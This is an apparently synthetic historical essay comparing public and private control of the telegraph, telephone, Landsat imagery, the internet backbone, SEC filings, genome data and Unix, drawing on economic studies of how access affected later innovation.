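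Congress kept the option to nationalise the telegraph through an 1866 law that let the government buy the lines at a price set by five appraisers. In 1871 President Grant asked Congress to merge the telegraph with the Post Office, arguing that this would cut prices and reach places where private companies would not build. A rival plan from the businessman Gardiner Hubbard would have given the whole industry to one private company with special privileges. Congress split between the two plans and passed neither. By 1914 members had introduced more than seventy bills for a postal telegraph and committees had reported in favour of the idea sixteen times, but none of the bills became law.

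The right to buy let Congress put off a decision indefinitely, because nothing changed unless it acted. In Britain, the expiry of the telephone licence forced a decision, since the National Telephone Company would have been unable to operate if the government had done nothing.

In *Network Nation* (2010), the historian Richard R. John gives a political explanation for the long private monopoly. According to John, business lobbies opposed turning the telegraph and telephone into services for the general public because they wanted to keep them as specialist services. The American telegraph became widely accessible only in 1910, forty years after Britain introduced a flat one-shilling rate. Western Union also had exclusive contracts with several hundred railways and with the main press associations. American newspapers therefore had less reason than British ones to campaign against Western Union,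 and some had good reason to protect it.

### The Kingsbury Commitment

The American telephone industry first went through a period of real competition. When Bell's main patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies entered the market, often in small towns and rural areas that the Bell System had neglected. Annual growth in the number of telephones rose from 6% to 20%. By 1907 AT&T, which owned the Bell System, had only about half the market. But the rival networks often didn't connect, so some customers needed two telephones.

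That year the bankers who had taken control of AT&T made Theodore Vail its president. Vail stopped trying to outbuild the independents and began buying them. He argued that the country needed a single telephone system. To make a monopoly acceptable, he dropped AT&T's opposition to price regulation.

Independent companies complained that the purchases broke competition law, and in December 1913 AT&T settled with the Justice Department. Under the settlement, known as the Kingsbury Commitment, AT&T agreed to stop buying direct competitors, sell its stake in Western Union, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. Many scholars have called the agreement weak because it let AT&T keep the telephone companies it had already bought. Janson and Yoo think it slowed mergers more than its critics acknowledge.

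In the same month as the agreement, Albert Burleson, President Wilson's Postmaster General, published a report calling for government ownership of the telegraph and telephone. Wilson already had doubts, and he lost interest once AT&T was under the agreement. The idea still had public support, which had grown during Vail's presidency of AT&T, according to a review of John's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2013).

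### Twelve months of federal control

The war gave Burleson another chance. In the summer of 1918 the telegraph operators' union was threatening to strike, and he told Congress that the government needed to be able to protect military communications. Supporters had to promise that federal control would end with the war, since Congress had ignored an earlier bill without that limit. The House passed the measure by 222 votes to 4. Wilson had indicated that he would use the power only if the operators went on strike. He signed the law on 16 July and issued the takeover order six days later, although there had been no strike.

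The Post Office had nobody who knew how to run a telephone network, so the existing managers stayed in charge. The government guaranteed AT&T's dividend and took on the financial risk. Burleson then introduced an installation charge that AT&T had wanted for years, raised long-distance rates by 20%, and approved higher local rates in March 1919. Together, these increases added about $50 million. Regulators in ten states got court orders against some of them, but the Supreme Court overruled those orders.

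Prices would probably have risen under any owner. AT&T's vice president told Congress that wages had gone up by about half during the war and copper had doubled in price. Even with higher rates, the Treasury had to pay the companies about $13 million. But people had supported government ownership because they expected lower prices, and Britain had cut some telephone charges soon after its takeover. The congressman who had sponsored the American law said he owed the country an apology.

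By the spring of 1919 Burleson had almost no allies. Telephone operators in New England had gone on strike against him in April, and the state commissions and the companies wanted their powers and networks back. Congress returned the wires at midnight on 31 July 1919, and AT&T kept its new installation charge. Janson and Yoo quote John's judgement that government ownership never again had "so prominent a place on the national political agenda" in the twentieth century. John and Laborie argue that a wartime telephone project of the army's Signal Corps also helped discredit government ownership.

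Janson and Yoo also argue that Burleson did a good deal to restore AT&T's monopoly. He ordered competing companies to plan mergers and approved 34 of them. That is a small number, and AT&T's market share had fifteen years to grow after his control of the telephones ended, reaching 80% by 1934. Their case is stronger on the law, because Burleson asked Congress in 1919 to let telephone companies merge with a regulator's approval, and Congress did so in 1921.

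They also doubt that the telephone was a natural monopoly at the time. Operators connected calls by hand, and a manual exchange could handle only about 10,000 lines, so a large city needed many exchanges with expensive cables between them. Federal data for 1916 show the cost per telephone rising with the size of the company. If that is right, customers gained from a single network because they could reach everyone, which didn't require a single owner. Connecting separate companies' networks was another way to achieve this, as in the earlier commitment to connect independents to AT&T's long-distance lines.

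For the next 65 years AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and public commissions set its prices and supervised its service. Under the test set out earlier, this counts as public access if a typical household can afford the service. For a long time many households could not. According to the University of Michigan, 39% of American farms had a telephone in 1920, but only 25% did after the Great Depression.

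### The patents that AT&T had to share

AT&T also owned Bell Labs, one of the world's leading industrial laboratories, which held thousands of patents. The Justice Department sued in 1949, accusing the Bell System of shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. The case was settled in 1956 through a consent decree, a court order that both parties accept. AT&T kept its network and factories, but it had to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones, and stay out of most unregulated business. That restriction later kept it from selling the Unix operating system as an ordinary product.

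Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used later citations to those patents as a rough measure of how much other inventors built on them, since a new patent normally cites the older ones it builds on. Citations might have risen after 1956 for reasons unconnected with the decree, such as a boom in electronics, so they compared Bell's patents with closely similar ones from other companies. They took the excess citations to Bell's patents as their estimate of the decree's effect.

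Watzinger and colleagues found a lasting increase in innovation. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that Bell's patents drew 17% more citations than the comparison patents, with most of the increase coming from young and small companies. Patent citations miss inventions that nobody patented, and the method depends on the matched patents being a fair guide to what would have happened to Bell's. Still, the matching rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, a general boom in the same fields.

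The increase came in markets outside telecommunications, and free patents produced no measurable gain in the telephone business. The most likely reason is that AT&T still bought most of its equipment from its own manufacturing arm, Western Electric, so a rival with a better telephone exchange had hardly anyone to sell it to. Access to the knowledge was enough for companies making other products, but anyone who wanted to compete with AT&T also needed access to its network, which the decree did not give them. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and the settlement of that case broke up the Bell System on 1 January 1984, the same year Britain sold most of British Telecom.

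### What differed between the two countries

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Post Office monopoly from 1869, with telephone companies on licences that expired | No federal monopoly, and a right to buy the telegraph that Congress never used |
| Organised users | Chambers of commerce and newspapers campaigned for state purchase | Business lobbies defended a specialist service |
| War | Played no part in the purchases | Made federal control possible in 1918 and set its end date |
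| Public finance | About £8 million for the telegraph | Telephone systems worth roughly $1.6 billion by 1918 |

Law best explains why the two countries treated the telephone differently. Once a British court had ruled that the telephone was a telegraph, the state held the right to run it, and private companies could do so only with its permission. American courts and legislators never did anything comparable, although officials in both countries were similarly hostile to the telephone monopoly. Beauchamp describes how both governments joined attacks on the telephone patents in *Government and the Telephone Patents in Britain and the United States, 1876-1897*.

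But legal differences cannot explain what happened to the telegraph. In 1868 the British government had no legal monopoly on telegraphy, so it could take over the service only by buying the companies. The US government already had a legal right to buy its telegraph companies. The British companies had also offered to accept price regulation, which gave Parliament a workable alternative to nationalisation. The larger difference was who wanted the state to take over. In Britain the most influential customers did, and both main parties agreed with them. In the United States the demand came from presidents, postmasters general and small parties such as the Greenbacks, while much of the business community was content with Western Union.

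The way each country made laws probably also mattered. In Britain ministers introduced the telegraph bill themselves, and because the opposition also backed purchase, even Benjamin Disraeli's minority government passed it in a few months. In the United States, even if the president recommended a postal telegraph, as Grant did, and a committee approved it, Congress could leave the question undecided for forty years.

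Wartime government control of the American wires did not last. The public did not want Burleson to keep them, and the promise he had needed to get the law passed also limited it. The British takeovers began more slowly and had far more support.

A purchase became harder for the United States every year because the price kept rising. Scudamore had warned in 1868 that a growing business gets more expensive to buy, and this happened on a much larger scale with the American telephone. A memorandum from the period of federal control, held by the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library, put the Bell System's property at about $1.2 billion and other telephone companies' at up to $400 million. It gave the expense of buying this property during a war as the main public objection to permanent government ownership. The writer thought the objection only provisional, because the government could keep paying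 the companies an annual sum for the use of their wires. Congress could have chosen that in 1919, but by then the unions, the state regulators and the companies all wanted the wires returned to private control.

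## Why did satellite images, the internet backbone and company filings change hands?

In 1984 the US government began handing its land-imaging satellites to a private company. Congress reversed that decision in 1992, and since 2008 anyone has been able to download the images free. The federal government also funded the early American internet backbone, but private carriers had taken over its work by 1995. That year the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, stopped relying on a private distributor for company filings and started publishing them free on its own website.

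The arguments in these cases were about who would pay to keep each service going and who could use it meanwhile. The price of buying out private owners, a major issue in the debates over the telegraph and telephone, hardly mattered because the government had paid for the satellites and part of the backbone, and the law required companies to hand over their filings.

### The sale of Landsat

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in July 1972. Each image covers a square of land about 185 km across. Taxpayers paid for the satellites, and the US Geological Survey (USGS) sold copies of the images to anyone in any country for only the cost of making them, which was $200 for a digital tape and $8 to $50 for a photograph. *The Landsat Legacy* (Williamson, 1997) describes this openness as partly a Cold War demonstration of the free exchange of information.

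The Carter administration moved Landsat to NOAA, the agency that runs the weather satellites, and expected private companies to take over eventually. The White House budget office told NOAA to recover its operating costs from sales. NOAA had forecast in 1980 that raising prices fivefold to tenfold would bring in $30 million to $40 million a year, compared with about $3 million in the 1970s. *The Availability of Landsat Data* (Draeger, Holm and colleagues, 1997) gives the American sales figures that followed.

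| Year | Who set the prices | Photographs sold | Average price | Digital tapes sold | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | USGS | 134,482 | $15 | 2,982 | $200 |
| 1984 | NOAA | 34,964 | $60 | 5,042 | $500 |
| 1986 | EOSAT | 19,061 | $125 | 7,808 | $1,000 |
| 1989 | EOSAT | 3,623 | $150 | 9,103 | $1,000 |

EOSAT, the private operator, took over in 1985, so most of the fall in photograph sales happened while the government was still in charge and raising prices to get customers used to commercial rates. Sales of tapes tripled even though their price rose fivefold. Some users were already switching from paper to computers, and the remaining buyers were mostly a few federal agencies and large companies that could afford the tapes. The newest and sharpest images cost far more than these averages. NOAA was already charging $4,400 for a tape of one in 1985, and NASA's *Open Data* gives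 $6,000 as the highest price of the commercial period.

President Reagan's officials wanted to sell the weather satellites too. Foreign governments warned that they would start charging the United States for weather data they had been providing free, and Congress blocked the sale in November 1983. Landsat had weaker defenders because no single agency depended on it. None of the three studies the Commerce Department commissioned supported selling it, but Landsat's supporters in Congress helped write the *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act* of July 1984 because they feared that Reagan would otherwise cancel the programme.

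### EOSAT's contract and the reversal of 1992

EOSAT was a joint venture between the electronics company RCA and Hughes Aircraft. It ran Landsats 4 and 5 under contract, set the prices, and was to build two more satellites with a federal subsidy. The Act obliged it to sell unprocessed images to every buyer on the same terms. Unlike AT&T, EOSAT faced no limit on its prices, so a duty to serve everyone did little for people who couldn't pay. The duty may even have kept poorer users out, since it left EOSAT little freedom to charge a university less than an oil company.

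In 1976, American universities bought more than 25,000 photographs and 270 tapes for $177,000. In 1988, they paid $330,000 for about 400 photographs and 380 tapes. At a United Nations meeting that July, the heads of the Indonesian, Pakistani and Sri Lankan imaging centres complained about the cost. EOSAT's terms also stopped buyers from sharing images, so two laboratories that needed the same picture each had to buy it.

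Even at these prices, EOSAT's sales covered only about $10 million of the system's annual running costs, which Williamson puts at $25 million to $40 million. The government withdrew its support for Landsat 7 and several times nearly shut down the existing satellites for lack of a few million dollars. *Remotely Sensed Data From Space*, a 1992 paper by OTA, the technology office that advised Congress, described the programme as having been in danger of failing.

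Four things had changed by then. American forces had made maps for the Gulf War from Landsat images, which they could share with allies because the images were not secret. France had launched a rival satellite, SPOT, in 1986, and U.S. officials didn't want it to dominate the market. Climate researchers had realised that a twenty-year record of the land surface was irreplaceable. And almost nobody still believed that selling images would pay for a new satellite. In the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of October 1992, Congress found that full commercialisation "cannot be achieved within the foreseeable future". The Act put the Defense Department and NASA in charge of the next satellite and limited the price of its images to the cost of filling an order.

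The Act did not help everyone at once. EOSAT kept its contract and continued to charge the general public $4,400 for the newest images, while a deal that took effect in 1995 let government agencies and researchers with federal agreements get them from USGS for $425. Landsat 6 failed to reach orbit in September 1993. The Defense Department then left the partnership in a dispute over money, and Landsat 7 did not launch until April 1999. For most of the 1990s the programme depended on Landsat 5, which had launched in 1984 and could have failed at any time.

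### What cheap images were worth

EOSAT's accounts recorded what buyers paid for the images but not what people did with them. The economist Abhishek Nagaraj found a way to measure part of that use. NASA had meant Landsat to photograph all the world's land from the start, but the satellites' tape recorders broke and clouds spoiled many pictures, so some regions had a usable image in 1972 and others did not get one until years later.

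Nagaraj (2015), in *The Private Impact of Public Maps*, divided the world's land into 9,493 blocks, each the size of one satellite image, and matched them to 740 significant gold discoveries between 1950 and 1990. He measured how a block's discovery rate changed after its first clear image, and compared this with the change in blocks that had no clear image yet. Comparing each block with its own past controls for lasting differences between blocks, such as richer geology, and comparing blocks within the same year controls for worldwide changes, such as a rise in the gold price.

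In an average year, companies reported a discovery in about 0.19% of blocks. A clear image raised that rate by about 0.15 to 0.16 percentage points, almost doubling it. The gain appeared after about seven years, roughly the time it takes to go from a promising map to a confirmed deposit. Each photograph had cost the exploration companies between $10 and $50, and by his rough estimate, each mapped block yielded an extra $17 million of gold over fifteen years.

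Small exploration companies made about one in ten discoveries before Landsat and about one in four in the mapped blocks. Large companies still made most of the extra discoveries, but small ones gained far more relative to where they had started, probably because they could not afford their own aerial surveys. These gains went mostly to places with secure property rights and clear mining laws. In the worst-governed third of regions, small companies did not benefit. The published version of the study, *The Private Impact of Public Data* (Nagaraj 2022), reported the same two main results.

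The comparison between early and late blocks is convincing, because the two groups had similar records before 1972 and NASA's planners took no advice from mining companies. Nagaraj's second method, which used a region's average cloudiness to predict when the region would get a clear picture, is weaker. It gave an estimate that mapping made a discovery about six and a half times as likely. Nagaraj acknowledges that cloudiness may not be a valid test, because cloudy places also tend to have thick vegetation, which hides rocks from prospectors on the ground.

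The gold study measures what happened when images were available and cheap, so it cannot show what the world lost because of EOSAT's prices. *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020) comes closer to measuring that loss by examining about 24,000 scientific publications that used or mentioned Landsat. The number published each year grew quickly before 1985, stalled in the commercial period, and grew again after 1995, when the price of an image fell from $4,400 to $2,500 and scientists could share images legally.

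They then compared places that Landsat had photographed often before 1985 with places it had photographed rarely, since cheaper access should matter more where there are more images to buy. Publications about the well-covered places rose about threefold relative to the others, and highly cited ones about sixfold. Scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked universities gained most. The price cut and the right to share arrived together, so the study cannot separate their effects, but sharing probably mattered more, because a typical project needed six images, which together still cost $15,000 at the new price, while a laboratory that could borrow them paid nothing.

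### Free release in 2008

USGS set the price of a Landsat 7 image at $600 in 1999. *Opening the archive* (2012) reports that USGS distributed about 25,000 images in 2001, the best year of paid distribution. If every customer paid full price, that brought in about $15 million, a small fraction of the cost of a satellite. The internet had made delivery almost free, and Barbara Ryan of USGS pressed for dropping the charge. She and Michael Freilich of NASA signed the policy in January 2008, and the whole archive was online by February 2009.

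By USGS's count, it sent out 53 images a day before the change and 5,775 a day afterwards. Users downloaded more than a million images in the 2009 financial year and about 2.5 million in 2010. A download is a weaker sign of use than a $600 purchase, and users probably never opened some of these images. But researchers could now follow one place through every image taken of it, which hardly anyone could have afforded before.

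The policy has survived proposals to bring the fees back. Many users came to rely on the data, and the government gave up little money. But free images don't pay for satellites, so Congress still has to decide whether to fund each new one. In its briefing *Landsat*, the Congressional Research Service (CRS) expected privatisation to come up again whenever members discussed the programme's future. In October 2026, Faleti reported in *EarthDaily Secures $3 Million NASA Task Order to Advance Landsat Integration* that NASA was paying a commercial satellite company to test its own images against Landsat's standards.

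Free public satellite imagery also stops at medium resolution, well short of the best pictures. Landsat 8 shows objects about the size of a baseball field. The 1992 Act allowed private companies to sell sharper images under federal licence, and by the mid-1990s they were planning satellites that could show objects one metre across. Since 1994 these licences have let the government restrict or cut off sales in a crisis. Satellite companies knew of this power before they built anything, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 under an order that nobody had foreseen.

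### How the internet backbone became private

In the late 1980s the main long-distance network of the American internet was NSFNET. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, had set it up to link universities and supercomputer centres. Merit, an organisation of Michigan universities, ran it with IBM and the telephone company MCI. The federal grant covered only a small part of the system's total cost. IBM and MCI contributed equipment and lines, and universities paid for their own connections.

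NSF limited the backbone to research and education. A company could use it to work with a university laboratory, but not to advertise or to send orders to a supplier. The rule kept subsidised lines from undercutting private carriers and created customers for them, since a business that wanted to trade online had to use another network. According to *Internet Ascendant, Part 2* (2020), Stephen Wolff, who ran NSF's networking programme, thought the agency should use its subsidy to create the first demand for a network and then withdraw, because it would be improper for government to compete with viable businesses.

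The plan ran into trouble over the company that operated the backbone. Merit's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) dates the founding of Advanced Network and Services (ANS), a non-profit, to September 1990. IBM and MCI gave ANS $10 million, and it ran the backbone as Merit's subcontractor. In 1991 ANS set up a for-profit arm to sell network services to businesses. Competitors complained that ANS was using a federally supported network to win commercial customers. In December 1991 William Schrader, who ran the rival carrier PSI, circulated a chronology of NSF's dealings with ANS and its backers.

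PSI and two other carriers had already formed the Commercial Internet Exchange, whose members passed on each other's traffic without charge. ANS at first refused to join, so some businesses that had paid to be on the internet could not reach each other. Harvard's Belfer Center attributes the dispute partly to engineering and federal rules that suited a research network but not a commercial one. In 1992 ANS agreed to connect, and Congress let NSF support networks that also carried commercial traffic.

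NSF stopped buying a national backbone instead of extending its contract with ANS. It paid for exchange points where any carrier could connect, and gave regional university networks a shrinking subsidy to buy service from any carrier that connected there. The old backbone closed on 30 April 1995. NSF kept a small, fast network for research.

The arrangement lasted because customers paid for it. The World Wide Web was attracting millions of businesses and households, and their subscriptions funded new lines much faster than NSF's budget could have. Businesses, which the old rules had largely shut out, could now use the internet freely. People who could not pay, or who lived where no carrier had built, had no right to service and no federal programme to complain to.

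### Open protocols and private wires

The most valuable part of the internet was its protocols, the rules that computers follow to address, split and deliver data. Researchers had developed them with military funding and published them for anyone to use without a licence, so the government sold no shares in the internet and transferred no patents. The network's change of ownership therefore didn't affect who could write software for it or attach a computer to it.

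A public owner decides who pays for a network's wires and which places get them, while an open protocol lets newcomers join without permission, whoever owns the wires. The US telephone system had neither for much of its history, and AT&T decided what customers could plug into it. After 1995, the internet had private wires but open protocols, and online shops, search engines and video services grew on it without needing a carrier's approval.

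Open interconnection was less secure. AT&T had promised in 1913 to connect its rivals, but the companies that took over from NSFNET made no such general promise. The exchange points became congested, and the largest carriers moved to private links with one another. They swapped traffic free with carriers of similar size and charged smaller ones.

In *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us* (2001), Kesan and Shah criticised the government for privatising the backbone and the system of internet names without securing competition in either. Events partly supported them. Regulators made MCI sell its internet business before WorldCom could buy the company in 1998, and two years later the Justice Department sued to stop WorldCom from buying Sprint, another of the largest carriers. The government had to use competition law against a danger of concentration that NSF might have addressed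 in advance by attaching conditions to the handover. Still, several carriers competed for customers after 1995, and leaving the backbone with ANS would probably have been worse.

### How company filings became free

American companies that sell shares to the public have had to file accounts and other disclosures with the SEC since the 1930s. EDGAR, the SEC's system for receiving the filings electronically, cost about $100 million. The SEC had first considered letting the accounting firm Arthur Andersen process the data for free in return for exclusive rights to sell it. In 1987 Congress banned such deals and required equal access to the data.

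The SEC then gave distribution to Mead Data Central, which ran the Lexis and Nexis databases, under a $13 million contract. Mead had to sell bulk copies at regulated prices to other data companies, which resold them to banks, investors and newspapers. AJR, a magazine for journalists, reported that anyone could read the files free in SEC offices in New York, Washington and Chicago, while people elsewhere had to pay a commercial vendor's hefty prices. Taxpayers had already paid for the system and companies had paid to write the filings, but a small investor in Ohio had to pay again to read them.

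Carl Malamud, who ran a non-profit called the Internet Multicasting Service, used an NSF grant to New York University to buy the wholesale tapes, which arrived by courier a day late. He put their contents online for free in January 1994. WatersTechnology's *Prospect Of Edgar Free On Internet Irks Data Vendors* reports that vendors were furious. Edward Markey, the congressman who announced the project, had presented it only as a possible supplement to private vendors, which would remain the main channel.

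Malamud could do this because the wholesaler had to sell to everyone and nothing stopped a buyer from giving the data away. EOSAT barred its customers from sharing what they bought, and universities went on paying for the same images for a decade. When information costs almost nothing to copy, one buyer who is free to republish it can end the retail market, so the right to share matters as much as the price.

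The grant was temporary, and Malamud announced that his service would stop in the autumn of 1995. Users wrote to the SEC in protest. The agency's data-processing staff asked why taxpayers should pay for companies and the press to get filings for free, and a commercial vendor offered a limited free service instead. Malamud offered to lend the SEC the computers it would need. In August the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, announced that the agency would make the database widely available itself, and its service opened in the last week of September.

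Love (1995), who had campaigned for free access, credited the public comments, a White House official who had urged the SEC on, Malamud's advocacy and the popularity of his site. Love had reason to stress advocacy, but the site's popularity was probably decisive. Malamud had already shown that the service was cheap and that people wanted it, so the SEC was deciding whether to take away something they were using. TAP-INFO's *Crown Jewels* (1995) reported that within days vendors were lobbying to stop the SEC from giving out the filings in bulk. Ending bulk distribution would have made it more expensive for new companies to enter the vendors' market. The bulk data stayed free, and the vendors went on selling faster delivery and better searches.

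### Who pays for the next version

Publishing company filings took little money after 1995 because the law already required companies to write them every quarter, and the SEC had to collect them to do its job. Once someone has paid to produce a dataset, giving it away costs little more than running a server. The same was true of the human genome sequence, which public and private projects later competed to produce.

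Landsat needed new satellites. Officials estimated in 1992 that building, launching and operating Landsat 7 for five years would cost $880 million, or about $176 million a year, when EOSAT's American sales had never reached $15 million. No plausible price for the images would have closed that gap. For several years there was a real possibility that old images would be cheap and there would be no new ones.

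The backbone also needed replacing quickly, because traffic doubled in a year. But its users could pay for the replacement, since each of them benefited directly from being connected. Landsat's benefits reached people who never bought an image, such as farmers, flood planners and the shareholders of mining companies, and a private operator could not charge them. A government that hands over such a system needs to know how much of the next version its customers would pay for. The same question applies to frontier models, since their developers must keep training new ones.

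The three cases don't show that the public sector always renews infrastructure well. Congress put off decisions about Landsat for years, and the agencies quarrelled over the design of a satellite that everyone agreed they needed. The programme survived these delays because Landsat 5 kept working.

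## When has control over copyable knowledge held, and when has it failed?

Landsat images were cheap to copy, but someone had to keep launching satellites to take new ones. A gene sequence, a program or a mathematical method doesn't go out of date in the same way. Anyone who wants to charge for such knowledge, or keep it from an enemy, has to stop others from copying it or working it out for themselves.

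### The Bermuda rules

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to sequence all human DNA. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about 90% of the human sequencing. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces how the project came to give its results away.

In February 1996 about fifty scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had been sequencing the DNA of a nematode worm, proposed that the large laboratories put their new human sequence online every day, long before any journal published it. Their reasons were largely practical. Laboratories that could see each other's results would avoid sequencing the same stretch twice and catch mistakes sooner. Daily release would also make it harder to patent fragments of genes whose function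 nobody knew, because a published sequence is no longer new.

Several delegates worried about errors in raw data. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who stayed away in protest, said a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to find out whether its machine was running properly. Craig Venter, who then ran a private research institute, made a similar objection in *Science*.

The delegates endorsed the proposal, but most had no power to bind their governments. The funders enforced it through their grants. The Wellcome Trust made daily release a condition in 1996, and the American genome institute, NHGRI, adopted a 24-hour rule in April 1997. The German research ministry had planned to give a group of drug companies three months' private access to its laboratories' data. American officials warned that this would put Germany outside the project, and by 1998 the ministry had exempted its human sequencing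 laboratories from the plan. Even so, compliance was loose, and in 1997 some centres released data only every three months.

Eisenberg (2000), in *Genomics in the public domain*, points out that the funders had a financial motive too. They expected to pay for later research that used the genome, so they would have had to cover any fees a private owner charged. For the same reason, the drug company Merck paid Waterston's laboratory in 1994 to publish fragments of human genes. It feared that smaller companies would patent them and demand fees. By August 1995 the laboratory had released about 163,000 sequences.

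### Celera's challenge

In May 1998 Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later named Celera, that would sequence the genome within three years for far less money than the public project. Celera would break the whole genome into random fragments, read them, and have computers fit the overlapping ends together. The public project mapped the genome first and then sequenced it piece by piece, which was slower but left fewer gaps.

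Venter suggested that the public scientists could sequence the mouse genome instead. Some commentators called for an end to federal funding, and a House committee held a hearing that June. Francis Collins, who led the American side of the public project, told the committee that Celera's promise to publish its data every quarter was not binding, and that the company's shareholders might later decide to stop giving the sequence away.

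Congress let the public project continue, and the Wellcome Trust increased its funding. The project moved its target for a finished sequence from 2005 to 2003 and planned to produce a rougher draft first. It also bought the same new sequencing machines as Celera, from a sister company of Celera. Celera used the public project's data, which the daily-release rule allowed.

The two sides discussed working together, but on 7 March 2000 the Sanger Centre, Sulston's laboratory, announced in *Genome talks collapse over commercial ownership* that they could not agree. It said the public project had by then sequenced more than twice as many DNA letters as Celera. A week later President Clinton and Prime Minister Tony Blair jointly endorsed the rapid release of raw genome data. Biotechnology shares fell sharply because investors wrongly thought the two leaders had rejected all gene patents. The race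 ended officially in a tie at the White House that June, and both sides published drafts in February 2001.

Celera attached conditions to its draft genome. Smaglik (2000) reported in *Nature* that publicly funded scientists could download up to a million DNA letters without signing an agreement, while privately funded ones had to promise not to commercialise their results or pass on the data. *Celera to stop charging for genome data* (Progress Educational Trust, 2005) describes the allowance as weekly. At that rate, downloading the genome's roughly three billion letters would have taken more than fifty years. Celera also gave away the data on DVD, but only to people who agreed not to redistribute it. It charged drug companies $5 million to $15 million a year for its database, and universities $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory.

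Customers paid these prices even though they knew the public project would publish every one of Celera's genes by 2003. Venter said they didn't want to wait. Once the public sequence was complete, they had little reason to renew. Pollack (2005), in *Celera to Quit Selling Genome Information*, reported that Celera had about 25 companies and 200 academic institutions as subscribers at its peak. Its revenue fell from $121 million in the year to June 2002 to about $30 million three years later. In 2005 it closed the subscription business and gave its data to a federal database.

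### What two years of exclusivity cost

The economist Heidi Williams used this short monopoly to measure how much a private owner can discourage later research. In *Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams 2012, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2013), she identified 1,682 genes that Celera had sequenced before the public project did. She compared them with 2,851 other genes sequenced in 2001, which were free from the start.

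By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on how each Celera gene affected people's traits or health, compared with 2.1 for each of the other genes. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

That comparison exaggerates the damage. Public scientists had started with genes that they already linked to diseases, so the ones left for Celera were probably less promising. Scientists had written fewer papers about them even before anyone sequenced them. When Williams adjusted for those earlier papers, the gaps in most of her measures narrowed to about 20% to 30% of the average for all genes.

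She then followed each Celera gene over time. The number of new papers about a gene jumped in the first year after the public project released it, and stayed at the higher level. Researchers therefore probably hadn't just held back finished papers until the restrictions ended, since a backlog would have produced only a brief burst.

Her cleanest test used only Celera genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier papers about the genes did not predict which ones it released first. The two groups soon attracted similar numbers of new papers each year. But scientists knew less about the genes released in 2003 for most of the rest of the decade, and the results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year's research.

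The size of the effect is surprising because most academics could use the data for free. Williams suggests that the terms made some of them nervous. One scientist didn't know whether she could share the data with her graduate students. Companies had to negotiate a licence for any product, usually after they had spent money developing it, which weakened their bargaining position. They also had to describe their idea to Celera, which might have developed it itself.

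Williams did not try to judge whether the world would have been better off without Celera. Celera's entry probably sped up the public sequence by a year or two, and that benefit could outweigh the losses on 6% of genes. Some researchers may also have moved to other genes instead of giving up.

Gene patents seem to have done less harm than Celera's contracts. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2015) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and also used differences in leniency among patent examiners. It found no important effect of gene patents on later research with either method. A patent application makes the gene's sequence public, and owners of human gene patents very rarely went to court. Celera's customers had to accept a contract to see the full data on useful terms, so its control affected research from the start.

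### Unix: cheap copies and guarded code

Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began developing the Unix operating system at AT&T's Bell Labs in 1969. A 1956 consent decree kept AT&T out of the computer business, so at first it could not sell Unix and licensed it to universities almost for free. Ritchie's Bell Labs web page *Old licenses and prices* describes the licence that a Dutch university signed in December 1974. The university paid a $150 administrative fee and no royalty, but it could use Unix only for teaching and research, and it could not disclose the code, or even the "methods and concepts" behind it, to outsiders.

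In practice the code moved easily between universities. Cole (2018), an engineer who used the system as a student in the 1970s, recalls in the memoir *UNIX* that a university would post a photocopy of its signed licence to another, and the two could then swap code. AT&T offered no support, so users had to fix problems together. The licence had created a group of users who treated the code as shared property.

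AT&T tightened the terms as Unix became valuable. By early 1984 the basic university price had risen to $800, and using Unix for a university's own administration cost about $16,000 more. AT&T guarded the source code, the version that programmers can read and change, as a trade secret. In 1977 John Lions, who taught computing in Australia, had produced a printed listing of the core of Unix with an explanation of how it worked. The listing was off sale within about a year, but programmers passed round photocopies for two decades.

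But Thompson and Ritchie had described the ideas behind Unix in a journal article in 1974, and copyright protects a program's code but not what it does. So a programmer could legally write another system that worked the same way, as long as they copied none of AT&T's code.

The University of California, Berkeley, went further and replaced AT&T's code in its own version of Unix. Spinellis's *A Repository of Unix History and Evolution* reconstructs the process from surviving copies. By June 1991 Berkeley could publish a system that was complete except for six files in its core. Lynne and William Jolitz wrote the missing files, and in March 1992 they released a version that ran on an ordinary personal computer.

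AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued the university and a company that sold a system based on its code. In the 1994 settlement, Berkeley removed three files and added copyright notices to about seventy others, and the subsidiary agreed not to sue anyone who built on the result. The lawsuit exposed very little copied code, but it put the legality of Berkeley's system in doubt for two years while a rival was growing.

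### GNU, Linux and a licence that keeps copies open

Richard Stallman, a programmer at MIT, announced in 1983 that he would write a free replacement for Unix, called GNU. He worried that a company could take free code, improve it and sell the result as a closed product. Berkeley's licence allowed this, and several companies did it.

Stallman's answer, the GNU General Public License of 1989, relies on copyright. Normally nobody may distribute a copyrighted program without the owner's consent. Under the licence, the owner consents in advance to copying, changing and even selling the program, provided that anyone who distributes a copy, altered or not, offers recipients its source code and gives them the same rights. A company that breaks this condition loses its permission and infringes copyright.

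By 1991 GNU had most of the tools of an operating system but no working core, the part that manages the hardware. That year Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, wrote one for his own computer and posted it online. He adopted Stallman's licence in 1992. Together, his core, Linux, and the GNU tools made a complete free system that anyone could use. Linux now runs most of the world's web servers and all of its fastest supercomputers.

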